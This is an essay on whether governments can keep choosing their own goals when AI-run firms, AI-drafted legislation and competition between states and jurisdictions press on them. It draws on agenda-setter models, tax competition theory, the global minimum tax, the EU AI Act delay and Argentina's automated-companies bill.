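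Owning shares gives the public an interest in the firms' profits. Suppose a fund owns a fifth of the dye industry and pays its income to 40 million adults. If a filter rule reduces the industry's value by £10 billion, the fund loses £2 billion, or £50 per adult. Some will think a clean river is worth £50, but they now have a new reason to vote against the rule. Norway reduces this conflict by investing its fund abroad, although the state also owns two-thirds of the oil company Equinor. The United States would find it harder to do this because so many of the largest AI companies are American.

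A government with savings can better resist pressure from AI-run firms. One that spends its AI revenue as it arrives has to give way when firms threaten to stop investing. Norway's sovereign wealth fund is worth several times what the government spends in a year, so Norway could withstand a long dispute with investors. A state could get some of the same protection by making firms commit in advance. Ohio, for example, requires large data centres to pay for at least 85% of their contracted electricity capacity for up to 12 years, even if they use less. This makes it more expensive for a company to leave after the state's utilities have built power lines for it.

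But a government with enough savings to ignore the firms may also be able to ignore its citizens. One answer is to pay the fund's income directly to citizens, so that politicians have to ask them for any of it back. Alaska comes close to this. It abolished its personal income tax in 1980 and lived largely on oil revenue for decades, and an oil fund has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. When oil revenue fell in 2016, the governor, Bill Walker, cut the dividend by about half. Two years later voters elected Mike Dunleavy, who had promised to pay it in full. The legislature refused to pay for most of what he had promised, and Alaskans have argued about the dividend ever since.

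## Governments that rely on AI to write and judge the rules

A government with plenty of savings may still not know how to write the rule it wants. Suppose ministers want the fish back, but dye chemistry has become so complicated that only AI systems can analyze it, and the dye makers and their suppliers own the best ones. Ministers who get their drafts and forecasts from the firms' AI could vote freely and still end up with roughly the rule the firms wanted, so the independence premise can fail even without financial pressure.

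### Four steps in making a rule

To make a rule, people choose a goal, draft the rule, forecast its effects and later check the results. In the dye makers' case, the legislature decides it wants fish in the river. A lawyer defines "waste" and writes the limit, an economist estimates how the limit will affect fish and jobs, and an inspector reports whether the fish came back.

AI can help with the last three steps while people keep control of the goal, provided they can tell whether the help served the goal they chose. This is hard because each step involves smaller choices. A draft rule that defines waste as solid matter permits dissolved dye. A forecast that covers the effects on jobs in detail and the effects on fish in one line makes a strict limit look like a bad idea. Checking matters most because it is how people would discover mistakes in the drafting and forecasting. If a legislature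 lets the same system write a rule and evaluate it, those mistakes may never be discovered.

Kulveit and colleagues expect politicians to still formally make the decisions, but to ask AI systems what laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is. A politician who asks what laws to pass has handed over the choice of goals. Asking the other two questions is less serious, although Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI could make the law so complex that ordinary people can no longer use or criticise it.

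Some researchers would involve AI in choosing goals too, because AI-run firms may act faster than any parliament. Edelman and colleagues imagine a company whose AI gets permits for a project that displaces thousands of people before they can object. A regulator could keep up if an AI system guessed what the public would approve based on what people had approved before. Edelman and colleagues object that such a system is accountable to nobody and assumes people's wishes stay the same. For example, a town that accepted river pollution from a dye works when it employed half the residents may feel differently once it employs only twelve people.

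Some would rather have AI record people's reasons. In one exercise, a language model interviewed Americans about how ChatGPT should answer delicate personal questions, and participants judged which values were wiser in each situation. Of a representative sample, 89% thought the process and the result were fair, even if their own value wasn't judged the wisest. That is encouraging, but no participant's job or local river was at stake.

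### A single take-it-or-leave-it offer

Drafting alone can give someone a great deal of power over the result. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models a vote in which one party writes the proposal and voters can only accept it or keep what they have.

Suppose the law allows each dye works 2 tonnes of waste a day. A new treatment plant can deal with more, so the legislature now wants a limit of 5, and it dislikes a limit more the further it is from 5 in either direction. The drafter wants the limit to be as high as possible, so it proposes 7.9. The legislature accepts because 7.9 is 2.9 away from 5, while the present limit is 3 away. It would have preferred any limit between 2.1 and 7.9.

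In general, if the legislature's ideal is *m* and the present limit *q* is lower, the drafter can get almost 2*m* − *q*. With an ideal of 5, the results are:

| Present limit | Limit after the drafter's offer |
|---|---|
| 0 | almost 10 |
| 2 | almost 8 |
| 4 | almost 6 |
| 6 | 6 |

In the last row, the drafter gets its way by proposing nothing, even though the legislature would vote for 5. In the other rows, the worse the present rule is, the more the drafter can ask for. Romer and Rosenthal therefore warned that forcing public agencies to justify their budgets from zero every few years could raise spending, because legislators would accept a large budget rather than lose the programme. Rules for AI-run firms could have the same weakness. If technology makes an old rule worse every year, legislators will accept increasingly bad replacements.

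The drafter may be sincere. Romer and Rosenthal had in mind officials such as a school superintendent who believes that schools need more money. They suggested testing the model in Oregon, where a school district that lost its budget vote reverted to an amount based on its 1916 spending, which for some districts was zero. The model predicts that voters in those districts would approve larger budgets, and in a 1982 study Romer and Rosenthal reported that the Oregon data supported this prediction.

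The model assumes that the drafter knows exactly what the legislature will accept. A human drafter who wasn't sure might propose 7 to be safe. An AI system that had read every speech and voting record could propose a number closer to the highest the legislature would accept. The model also assumes that legislators understand the proposal. If they rely on the drafter's own forecasts, and those forecasts make a limit of 10 look like 8, the drafter can get almost 10 accepted.

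A drafter who can make several offers may do better still. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, studied a drafter who adapts each proposal to the result of the last vote. Suppose three districts receive £30 million each and the drafter wants the money for a project of its own. It first proposes £31 million for each of the first two districts and nothing for the third. Next it offers £32 million to the first, £1 million to the third and nothing to the second. Finally it offers £1 million to the second, £2 million to the third and nothing to the first. Each proposal wins two votes to one, and the drafter ends up with £87 million of the £90 million.

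The districts in this example do not foresee later votes. Ali and colleagues prove that, across a wide range of policy questions, the drafter gets its favourite outcome even when legislators do foresee them, and whatever the initial rule. Parliamentary time and the labour of drafting have so far limited how many proposals anyone can make, and AI removes much of that labour.

### A second drafter

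Now suppose another drafter, who wants the limit as low as possible, can make an offer too. If the first proposes 7.9, the second can win with 2.2, which is slightly closer to 5. The first can answer with 7.7. Each has to move closer to 5 to beat the other, so they end up at 5. Romer and Rosenthal contrast their model with this kind of competition, in which the voter in the middle gets what she wants.

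Even a mediocre second drafter can limit what the first one gets. If the best draft a small public office can write works out at 6, the first drafter can't get more than 6, because the legislature would choose the office's version. But the two drafters must have different goals. If the dye makers' association and the company that supplies their AI both want a high limit, neither gains by undercutting the other, and the legislature receives two drafts close to 8. Two AI systems built on the same model might also produce drafts biased in the same direction without anyone intending it.

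Outside drafters influenced legislation long before AI. In 2019, USA Today, The Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity found that American state legislators had introduced at least 10,000 bills copied almost entirely from texts written by companies and campaign groups. More than 2,100 had become law. Legislators may have picked texts they already agreed with, so the figures don't measure how much the drafters influenced them. But a legislator with few staff and no technical expert is likely to use the text on offer.

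### Taxes designed by a machine

Researchers have tried letting AI design economic rules, mostly in simulations. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) simulates a small world in which four or ten artificial workers gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses. At the start of each of ten tax years, an AI planner sets the tax rate for each income band, and the revenue goes back to the workers in equal shares. The workers learn by trial and error to earn as much as they can for their effort, while the planner learns the same way to raise a measure of social welfare.

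Zheng and colleagues compared the planner with a standard tax formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. In a simple economy where people make one decision each, the two produced nearly the same tax. With four workers in the simulated world, the planner did 8% better on one measure of welfare and 12% better on another. With ten workers, the gains were 2% and 8.6%. Saez's formula assumes that taxing one person doesn't change anyone else's earnings. In the simulation, a higher tax on the best builder led it to buy less wood and stone, so the poorest workers earned less from selling them.

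The researchers chose the planner's objective, and their choice affected how the taxes ranked. Saez's tax always beat a version of the American federal income tax on a measure that gave extra weight to the welfare of low earners, but it often lost on one that multiplied equality by total output. So a legislature that asked an AI system for "the best tax" would be leaving the most important decision to whoever defined "best". Zheng and colleagues also found it impossible to explain the planner's tax rates intuitively, which a finance minister would presumably have to do. They wrote that the results were not ready for use in real policy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that the ranking of taxes holds only if people don't respond in ways the simulation leaves out. The artificial workers couldn't emigrate, for instance.

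Newer versions use language models. In *LLM Economist*, Karten, Li and colleagues (2025) gave 100 simulated workers short life stories and earning power based on American census data, and had a language model propose their tax rates. The researchers again chose how to measure welfare, and in one test it was 93% higher under the model's rates than under the federal ones. Much of this gain may come from the set-up, because a language model also judged whether each worker was satisfied with her taxes, and the researchers' penalty for dissatisfaction could halve a worker's welfare.

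The paper's abstract claims an improvement on Saez's approach, but in its results a tax based on that approach did better, outperforming the federal rates by 114%. *TaxAgent* (2025), by contrast, reports that a language model beat Saez's tax in its simulation. Neither result is strong evidence about real taxpayers.

Karten and colleagues also let the simulated workers elect the planner. In a run with three workers, two of them kept electing each other, and the third ended up about 25% worse off.

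### Rules that players voted for

In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) tested an AI-designed rule on people. Groups of four played an online game for money. Each round, one player received 10 coins and the other three received the same number or fewer. Each player decided how much to put into a common fund, which grew by 60% before a "referee" shared it out. Players tried two referees and voted for the one they wanted to play under again.

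Koster and colleagues first trained artificial players to imitate human ones, then trained an AI referee to win the artificial players' votes. The referee learned to reward people for the share of their coins they put in, so a player who gave 2 coins out of 2 did well, and it paid almost nothing to those who gave less than about half. It won 66% of human votes against equal shares and 61% against paying people in proportion to what they put in. It won only 54.5% against a rule that paid people by the share of their own coins they gave, with no reliable difference when inequality was greatest. Against human referees who had practised for about an hour and earned £2 for each vote, it won 63%.

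Koster and colleagues present the method as a way to avoid imposing researchers' values, since the players' votes decide what counts as good. But somebody still had to decide that the referee should maximise votes, which Koster and colleagues acknowledge can favour a majority at a minority's expense. Somebody also had to decide who would vote, and a referee elected by the dye works' shareholders would share things out differently from one elected by the town. Koster and colleagues reject "AI government" and want elected representatives to keep control of implementing policies.

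In a later game, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2024), in *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour*, gave the AI the different objective of maximising the total money players took home. Four people drew on a shared pool and chose how much to return, and the pool ran dry if they returned too little. The AI produced about 150% more for the players than the best of three simple rules, and shared it more equally. When the pool was low, the AI gave less to people who hadn't paid back, but it soon included them again.

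The researchers then studied what the AI was doing and wrote a simpler rule that people could follow. It worked about as well, and players liked it more. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) does the same in a simulation of many overlapping pools, turning an AI planner's behaviour into rules that people can read. A legislature could also use AI to find a good rule, then debate it and pass it in plain words, though a tax code is much more complex than a game with four players.

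### What governments have handed over

Governments have begun to use AI in lawmaking. In April 2025 the cabinet of the United Arab Emirates approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office, which is meant to connect laws with court rulings and data on their effects, and to use AI to suggest amendments. The Financial Times reported that the government expected to make laws 70% faster. The country's rulers still approve the laws, but a system that monitors the results and proposes the next change takes part in every step after the goals are chosen. It also influences the choice of goals, because it selects which problems to raise.

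In the United States, the Trump administration used AI to look for regulations to abolish. The Washington Post reported in July 2025 that a tool built by the Department of Government Efficiency was to review about 200,000 federal regulations, with the aim of removing half. The housing department had already used it on more than 1,000 sections of its rules. People had set the goal of having fewer regulations, and officials reviewed the tool's suggestions. But Wired had reported in April that housing staff had to justify any objection to the AI's suggestions. That made abolition the default and gave an official with hundreds of entries to review a reason to accept doubtful suggestions. One employee told the Post that the tool had made several errors about what the law said.

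ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the Department of Transportation planned to draft safety regulations with Google's Gemini and had already used AI on an unpublished aviation rule. The department's general counsel told staff he wanted rules that were "good enough", and a presenter suggested Gemini could do most of the writing. Staff would edit the drafts, and American law generally requires agencies to publish proposed rules and consider the public's comments. Those checks take time, so an agency that can draft a rule in minutes may be tempted to rush them.

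Britain has started by using AI for a more limited task, sorting responses to public consultations. In 2025 the Scottish Government used a tool called Consult on more than 2,000 responses about cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers. Officials checked and refined the themes the tool found, and the British government reported that the tool's results closely matched the officials'. Ministers still decided what to do about the procedures. But if officials stop reading the responses themselves, they won't notice when the tool obscures an unusual but important objection by grouping it under a broader theme.

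These announcements and press reports show who signs a rule, but not whether AI drafting changed the rule, which is what the agenda-setter model is about. To find out, a government could have officials and AI draft the same rule separately and publish both drafts.

### Building public expertise

AI could also break a drafter's monopoly. In Romer and Rosenthal's model, the drafter is powerful because nobody else can put forward an alternative. In practice, this is partly because good alternatives take a lot of work to write. A legislator with two assistants could now use AI to get five versions of a river law in an afternoon, with the weaknesses of each.

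She could also test a rule before passing it by asking an AI system for the cheapest way to comply, then closing loopholes such as the longer outflow pipe. In *The AI Economist*, high earners learned to pay less tax by moving income between years, which the researchers had not programmed them to do. And if AI made audits cheaper, strict rules would do less to protect large firms from smaller competitors.

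Most of these benefits depend on whose AI the legislator uses. If all five versions come from a system that the dye makers' supplier has tuned, they aren't independent drafts. A public body should use models from competing developers and run at least one on its own computers, where the supplier can't change it unnoticed. It also needs its own measurements of the river, and staff who can recognise a bad draft even when every model rates it well.

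The British government set up the UK AI Security Institute to build such expertise, starting it as a taskforce in 2023 with £100 million. It recruited researchers who could have worked for AI companies. The institute tests the companies' most capable models, often before release, and has published its testing software so that others can check its methods. A minister can get an assessment of a new model from people who don't work for its developer. But the companies give the institute access voluntarily, and one that disliked its findings could let it see less of the next model. To be independent, such a body needs a legal right to test models and funding that doesn't come from the companies.

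The Dutch Central Planning Bureau, whose forecasts Tinbergen described, has gone further in serving rival drafters. Since 1986 it has calculated the effects of parties' election programmes, so voters can compare them using forecasts that none of the parties produced. Critics complain that parties now write policies to score well in the bureau's models, and a goal that the models leave out, such as more fish, does not improve a party's score. Even an independent forecaster can therefore influence which goals parties pursue. Publishing the models and having more than one forecaster help limit this influence.

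A legislature can also lose expertise. The US Congress set up its own Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to explain new technologies to members of both parties. In 1995 it stopped funding the office, which had cost about $20 million a year, and members had to rely more on government agencies, outside experts and lobbyists.

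## States that compete for mobile firms and capital

Even a minister with savings, good advisers and a well-drafted rule may hesitate because the dye works can leave. If she requires filters and the country across the border doesn't, the owner can build there and ship the dye back. Economists have studied this problem mostly as tax competition, in which governments lower taxes to attract or keep mobile firms and capital.

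### A tax that one country levies alone

Zodrow and Mieszkowski (1986) set out the standard model in *Pigou, Tiebout, Property Taxation, and the Underprovision of Local Public Goods*. The model has many identical jurisdictions, each with a fixed amount of land. Capital moves freely between them until it earns the same after-tax return everywhere, and each jurisdiction is too small to affect that return.

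Suppose the return on an extra unit of capital in a small country is 10 − *k*, where *k* is the number of units already there, and investors can earn 4 elsewhere. With no tax, they invest until the return falls to 4, at 6 units. Production is then worth 42. Investors receive 24 of it, and the other 18 goes to residents through the land they own.

Now the country taxes each unit of capital at 2. Investors still insist on 4 after tax, so they need 6 before tax, and only 4 units stay. Residents earn 8 from their land and the government collects 8, for a total of 16. Investors lose nothing, because the capital that left earns 4 elsewhere. Residents pay the whole tax and lose another 2 because profitable investments went abroad.

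A smaller tax would do less damage but would still be a mistake. At a tax of *t*, the country keeps 6 − *t* units of capital, and residents and their government together get

½(6 − *t*)² + *t*(6 − *t*) = 18 − ½*t*²

which is highest when *t* is zero. The result does not depend on these numbers. If *F*(*K*) is output and *r* the return available elsewhere, firms invest until *F*′(*K*) = *r* + *T*, where *T* is the tax. Residents and government get *F*(*K*) − *rK*, and a small rise in the tax changes that by

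(*F*′(*K*) − *r*) × d*K*/d*T* = *T* × d*K*/d*T*

This is negative for any positive tax, because capital leaves when the tax rises. A government that could instead charge every resident a fixed sum (a head tax) would therefore not tax capital.

A filter rule that costs investors 2 per unit of capital drives away just as much capital and brings in no revenue. Residents' income falls from 18 to 8, so a country acting alone should require filters only if a clean river is worth at least 10 to its people.

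### When every country levies it

If all countries tax capital at 2 per unit, moving it to another country doesn't avoid the tax. As long as the world's total stock of capital stays the same, each country keeps its 6 units and collects 12.

| | No tax | One country taxes | Every country taxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital in the country | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Residents' income from land | 18 | 8 | 18 |
| Tax revenue | 0 | 8 | 12 |
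| Total for residents and government | 18 | 16 | 30 |
| Investors' return per unit after tax | 4 | 4 | 2 |

This time investors pay the whole tax. The 12 is a transfer, so if each country's residents owned 6 units of capital in equal shares, they would lose as investors exactly what they gained as taxpayers. The agreement matters more where a few people own the AI-run firms and everyone else owns little. It works less well if lower returns lead people to save less, because the stock of capital then shrinks and residents bear part of the tax.

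Each government would still gain by abolishing its tax if the others kept theirs, because it would attract 8 units of capital and its residents would get 32 instead of 30. Governments then face the same prisoner's dilemma as the dye makers, but have no cartel office or legislature with authority over them.

Zodrow and Mieszkowski were mainly interested in how tax competition affects public services when governments can't rely on head taxes. Suppose every country taxes capital at 2 per unit, and one considers raising its tax by 0.1 to pay for schools. The capital that stays would bring in about 0.6 more, but 0.1 units would leave, reducing revenue by 0.2. Residents would give up 0.6 of income for 0.4 of revenue, or £1.50 for every £1 spent. The government would therefore turn down a school worth £1.20 for each pound it cost. If all countries raised the tax together, no capital would move and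 the school would be worth building.

Governments now avoid much of this problem by taxing wages, since workers move less readily than money. If AI shrinks wages, governments will be less able to rely on taxing them.

Some economists think competition between governments is healthy. Brueckner contrasts the standard model with the tradition of Charles Tiebout, in which people move to the places whose services suit them, so that competing localities cater to different tastes. Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan argued in *The Power to Tax* (1980) that mobility protects people from governments that would otherwise tax too much. Their argument has merit where governments waste money, but the threat of departure works equally well against a tax that residents want.

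A better-designed tax, such as Wallerstein and Przeworski's steady tax on uninvested profits, would help because it need not drive away mobile capital. But it raises money only from investments that earn more than the ordinary return. A firm that earns this extra profit from software it could run anywhere still has a reason to run the software where the tax rate is lower.

### Falling rates and steady revenue

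Corporate tax rates have fallen much as the model predicts. According to the Tax Foundation, an American research group, the average rate across countries dropped from about 40% in 1980 to about 23.5% in 2024. But in the rich countries of the OECD, corporate tax brought in a larger share of GDP in 2022 than in 1980, partly because governments removed deductions as they cut rates and partly because profits grew.

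Corporate tax rates might also have fallen everywhere because finance ministers were influenced by the same economists. Devereux, Lockwood and Redoano tried to separate this explanation from competition in *Do Countries Compete over Corporate Tax Rates?* (2008), which covers 21 rich countries from 1982 to 1999. They estimated that when other countries cut their rates by one percentage point on average, a country cut its own by about 0.7 points. The response was strongest among countries that let capital move freely, which is hard to explain by shared ideas alone. Chirinko and Wilson (2017), however, accounted for shocks that hit all American states at once and found that states tended to move their taxes on capital in opposite directions.

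Investment responds to tax, though less completely than in the model. De Mooij and Ederveen (2003) compared 25 studies and found that a one-percentage-point rise in a country's tax rate reduced foreign investment there by 3.3% on average. Firms can move reported profits more easily than factories. Tørsløv, Wier and Zucman estimated that multinationals shifted 36% of their foreign profits to tax havens in 2015. An AI company is well placed to do this because, as Irwin and colleagues point out, it can transfer its intangible assets to an affiliate in a low-tax country without moving any equipment.

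### The 15% minimum

In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed to a minimum tax of 15% on the profits of multinationals with annual revenue of at least €750 million. If a group's subsidiary pays only 5% in a haven, the country where the parent company is based can collect the other 10%. If that country doesn't, others where the group operates can. A haven therefore gains little by undercutting the minimum. Bermuda, which had no corporate income tax, introduced one of 15% for large multinationals in 2025.

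Countries can still compete for real investment. Before calculating its top-up tax, a company may exclude profit equal to a share, eventually 5%, of its payroll and of the value of its buildings and equipment. An AI-run firm with twelve employees can exclude little for payroll, but a data centre full of chips allows a large exclusion for equipment.

The United States never adopted the rules. In 2025 Congress considered an extra tax on investors from countries that applied them to American companies, and in June the G7 agreed to exempt American groups if Congress dropped the tax. In January 2026 the wider group of countries accepted this "side-by-side" arrangement. For financial years from 2026, groups with American parents are exempt from both top-up rules, though they still owe any minimum tax that a country charges on profits made within its borders. The United States has its own minimum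 tax on foreign profits, but it lets companies average across countries, so high taxes in Germany can offset low taxes in a tax haven.

The minimum tax shows that governments can limit tax competition by agreement, without a world legislature. The exemption shows how much such an agreement depends on the largest economy. Many leading AI companies are American, so the agreement constrains them less than it does their foreign rivals.

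### Selling company law

States also compete to have firms incorporate under their law. An American company can incorporate in one state and do all its business in others, and the law of the state where it incorporates governs relations between the company's owners and managers. Delaware gets roughly a quarter of its budget from company fees and taxes. In March 2025, after Tesla and several other companies had left for Texas or Nevada, Delaware made it harder for shareholders to sue those who control a company.

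LoPucki (2018) argued in *Algorithmic Entities* that this competition would prevent governments from keeping AI-controlled companies out. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern had shown how someone could put software in sole control of a limited liability company, a common American business form, and had said that legislatures could easily amend the law if they disliked the idea. LoPucki replied that a legislature would be reluctant to lose charter sales, and that if it did act, founders would buy a charter from another government. He did not expect courts to solve the problem either. In *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, Bayern (2019) also disputes the view that courts would find a way to block such companies.

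Governments often don't know who controls the companies they charter. LoPucki filed a Delaware tax report for a corporation without naming any director, and the state continued to list it as in good standing. He also cites researchers who sent 7,462 requests for anonymous companies to 3,773 incorporation services in 181 countries. Of those services, 22% asked for no identity documents.

LoPucki's forecast about disclosure has a mixed record. He cited an estimate that a bill requiring companies to name their real owners had a 1% chance of passing, but Congress passed a later version in 2021. Then in March 2025 the Treasury exempted all companies formed in the United States. The outcome is close to what he expected, but the exemption came from the federal government, which doesn't sell charters.

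Argentina offers a more direct test. In May 2026 President Javier Milei's government sent Congress a bill for "automated companies" that could operate without employees. According to iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados que podrán operar con inteligencia artificial* ("The government proposes companies without employees that can operate with artificial intelligence"), researchers at the University of Buenos Aires concluded that the bill's original text allowed boards made up of AI agents. Federico Sturzenegger, the minister in charge, promoted the plan as LoPucki would have predicted, saying it rested on freedom, limited liability and a good tax environment (La Nación, *Para Sturzenegger, la Argentina "tiene una oportunidad de ponerse delante del mundo"*, 2026).

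The Senate was less keen. Río Negro's *La alerta global por la IA llegó al Congreso* ("The global alarm over AI reached Congress") reports that senators from several parties said privately they would not vote for autonomous companies after that year's warnings about AI safety. In August the government's leader in the Senate, Patricia Bullrich, announced that the bill would require responsible humans. Sturzenegger later described the compromise as human supervision with autonomous operation. The bill was still before the Senate in early October.

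Argentina's government badly wanted the business but backed down for political reasons, which is hard to explain on LoPucki's account. But his argument requires only one willing jurisdiction, and we can infer little from Argentina's retreat about the next candidate. A founder could also meet the new requirement by paying somebody to sign as the responsible person.

A country can set conditions for AI-run firms even when they are chartered abroad. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026), the scholars Arbel, Goldstein and Salib propose companies that AI systems run and humans own, with a public register of owners and a digital key that proves which company an AI agent acts for. They criticise the Argentine bill for leaving these out. They would make registration compulsory in fields such as finance and health care, and they expect trading partners elsewhere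 to ask for it. A government could require registration from anyone doing business on its territory. An AI-run firm could still buy its charter abroad, but it would have trouble opening a bank account without registering.

### Land, power and customers

In Zodrow and Mieszkowski's model, capital earns the same return everywhere, but much real investment earns more in one place than in another. Suppose a data centre beside a hydroelectric dam earns 7 on each unit of capital and would earn 4 anywhere else. The government can take almost 3 in tax before the owner gains by building elsewhere, because the extra profit comes from the river, which can't be moved.

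Machines are harder to move once installed, so investors ask for promises before they build. Argentina's "Súper RIGI" bill, which passed the lower house in June 2026, offers tax, customs and currency advantages for investments above $1 billion, as Convergencialatina's *Lower house approves Super RIGI bill in first vote* reports. Senate committees have since backed a version that, according to the strongly critical El Destape's *El Senado avanza con el Súper RIGI* ("The Senate moves forward with the Súper RIGI"), would protect projects for 30 years against changes in tax, currency, economic or environmental law that reduce their profits. If a data centre dried up a river in year five, a newly elected government that had no part in the deal might be unable to do much about it until year 30, because an earlier government had promised this protection to compete for the investment.

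A firm can move its computing to another jurisdiction more easily than it can move a data centre. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* warns that a tax on electricity or water could lead AI companies to look for the lowest-tax jurisdiction or send their computing offshore. An AI-run firm also has few employees to persuade to move, which removes a common obstacle to leaving.

A company can move its servers more easily than its customers. It would have to give up the Greek market to avoid a Greek token tax of the kind Irwin and colleagues favour, because moving its servers to a tax haven would make no difference.

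Foreign governments can still object to taxes on revenue from local users. Several countries have introduced these digital services taxes for large technology companies, and the United States has threatened tariffs in response. Canada cancelled its tax in June 2025, the day before the first payments were due, to restart trade talks with Washington. Canada was vulnerable to this pressure because its exporters needed American customers, even though the Canadian users had not left. Irwin and colleagues suggest that groups of countries adopt token taxes together, because it would be harder to retaliate against all of them.

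### Rules for whatever is sold

Governments can regulate sales as well as tax them. A market-access rule applies to everything sold in a territory, wherever it was made. If a country bans a toxic dye from its shops, a dye maker cannot escape the ban by moving abroad.

A state's strict rules can even spread to other states. US law has long let California set stricter car exhaust standards than the rest of the country, and since 1977 it has let other states adopt them. Carmakers that had to build cleaner cars for California had less reason to resist the same standard elsewhere. The political scientist David Vogel called this the California effect in *Trading Up* (1995). The effect depends on who has final authority over the rules. In June 2025 Congress and President Trump revoked the federal permission for California's plan to end sales of new petrol cars by 2035, and California sued.

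Anu Bradford, a law professor, described a similar "Brussels effect", in which companies follow European Union rules worldwide. She thought it required a large market, capable regulators and strict rules. The rules also have to target something that can't leave, such as consumers, and companies must find it cheaper to make one product than several. Apple, for example, gave iPhones the EU's standard charging port everywhere. It opened iPhones to rival app stores in the EU but not worldwide, because software is easy to vary by country. Much of an AI product is also easy to vary. A developer may train one model for the world but switch filters and features on or off for each country.

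Market size matters because a firm can always decline to sell. If complying with a rule costs a dye maker £5 million a year, it will comply to keep a market that earns it £50 million a year but withdraw from one that earns it £3 million. So a small country has to copy a larger country's rule or join with other countries.

Unlike a ban on toxic dye, a rule requiring filters governs how a firm makes its product, and nobody can tell from a tin whether its factory had a filter. The EU's carbon border charge deals with this problem for greenhouse gases. Since January 2026, importers of steel, cement, aluminium, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity have owed a charge on the emissions from making them, set at the price of European permits. If producing a tonne of steel emits two tonnes of carbon dioxide and permits cost €70, the full charge is €140, less any carbon price already paid abroad. A steelmaker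 therefore can't avoid paying for carbon on the steel it sells in Europe by moving to a country without a carbon price.

The charge is starting small because European producers still get most of their permits free, and importers pay only as those free permits are phased out between 2026 and 2034. It also doesn't help European steel sold outside the EU, where competitors may pay no carbon price. The principle would suit the dye works well, but the customs office would need reliable figures on waste from foreign factories, and it has no inspectors there.

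### The delay of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act is a market-access rule. It binds companies based anywhere if they sell AI systems in the EU or if people there use their systems' results. Its duties for high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applications or assess borrowers, were due to apply from August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amending law has delayed them to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

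The European Commission gave practical reasons for the delay. The technical standards that tell companies how to comply were late, and many member states had not yet appointed the authorities to enforce the Act. The Commission also wanted to reduce costs for European business. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and BNP Paribas, had asked for a two-year pause, citing competitiveness. The Commission refused at first but proposed a delay that November. The American government had been threatening tariffs over European digital rules, though the Commission denied acting under pressure.

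The usual threat to relocate can't explain much of this, because an AI developer that moved to Texas would have the same obligations on its European sales. Companies that use AI are in a weaker position. A dye works in Belgium that uses AI to assign shifts has to meet the high-risk rules. A rival in Turkey can run its factory without meeting them and sell the same dye in Brussels, since the Act regulates the AI and not the dye. The carbon charge covers that gap for steel, but no similar charge covers goods made with AI.

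The EU retreated only in part. It kept the original schedule for the duties on general-purpose models, which fall most heavily on large American developers. The amending law also banned, from December 2026, AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. This record is consistent with a regulator that can hold foreign sellers to its rules but worries about what those rules cost its own producers.

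The late standards are a real obstacle, so the delay alone doesn't prove that competition forced the EU to postpone the duties. If the standards are ready by December 2027 and the EU postpones the duties again, late standards won't explain that second delay.

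## Rivalry between states and the need for rules above them

The dye maker could not afford a filter on her own, so she looked to the legislature to require everyone to install one. But the legislature's country has rivals too. Governments compete for firms, capital and military power, and a country that falls behind militarily can lose its security. If competition leaves firms no choice of goals, it may leave states none either. People would then have to set their goals through agreements between states, and there is no legislature or police force above states to enforce those agreements. This regress objection challenges the independence premise, that competition does not force the rule-makers' choice.

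### How competition shapes states

Morgan MacInnes, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe make the strongest case for the objection in *Anarchy as Architect*, published in International Studies Quarterly (2024). They argue that competition strongly influences how far states support human flourishing. Kulveit and colleagues quote their line that, under competition, "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people". Even an invention that looks beneficial can leave people worse off if it helps unequal states to compete. Farming may be an early example. Many early farmers were shorter and less healthy than foragers, but farmland fed more people, and therefore more soldiers, than the same area of forest.

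AI could have a similar effect. Suppose two countries of equal size have automated all their production. One reinvests everything it makes and grows by 10% a year. The other gives a fifth of its output to its citizens, who no longer work, and grows by 8%. After twenty years the first economy is about 44% larger and can buy more weapons. The second country may then have to cut what it gives its citizens, even if they voted for it freely. In the past a country lost less by feeding and schooling its people, because they became better workers and soldiers.

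History supports part of this argument. Spruyt (1994), in *Institutional selection in international relations*, argues that sovereign territorial states had competitive advantages over other forms of political organisation. They standardised things such as weights and measures, which was associated with a greater capacity to wage war. But competition led to different forms of state in different conditions. According to *War interaction capacity and the structures of state systems*, it produced large, decentralised empires where states were thinly spread and large, centralised states where they were crowded together. Competition sped up centralisation only where rulers already had reasons to prefer direct rule.

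The country with the larger economy doesn't always win, either. North Korea is far poorer than its enemies and has stayed independent, partly because an attacker would suffer such heavy losses. The generous country can stay independent with a smaller economy if defence remains easier than attack, but not if AI makes attack easier, perhaps by finding ways into every power grid.

### How states differ from firms

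About half of new American businesses close within five years, while very few states have been conquered outright since 1945. A government whose rules cost more than its neighbour's usually ends up somewhat poorer than it would have been, and can continue that way for decades. The selection premise is therefore much weaker for states than for firms. But fear can put some of the same pressure on states. *Technological change and the international system* finds, using two hundred years of data, that countries adopted new technology faster when power was less concentrated in a few states. It attributes this to leaders wanting to avoid being open to attack or coercion.

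States are also few, and only the United States and China have leading AI industries, which helps. In the layoff model, two firms automated less than ten firms did, because each bore half of the damage it caused. Two countries that build most of the world's powerful AI would likewise suffer much of the harm from building it carelessly.

Finally, states can bargain openly, which competition law often forbids firms to do. They can trade a concession on computer chips for one on rare minerals and let each other's inspectors in. Under a 1987 treaty, American and Soviet inspectors checked the destruction of nearly 2,700 missiles. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew and accused Russia of breaking it. AI is harder to inspect than missiles because anyone with access to a model can copy it. But training the largest models takes data centres that use as much electricity as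 a city, and inspectors could find those and count the chips.

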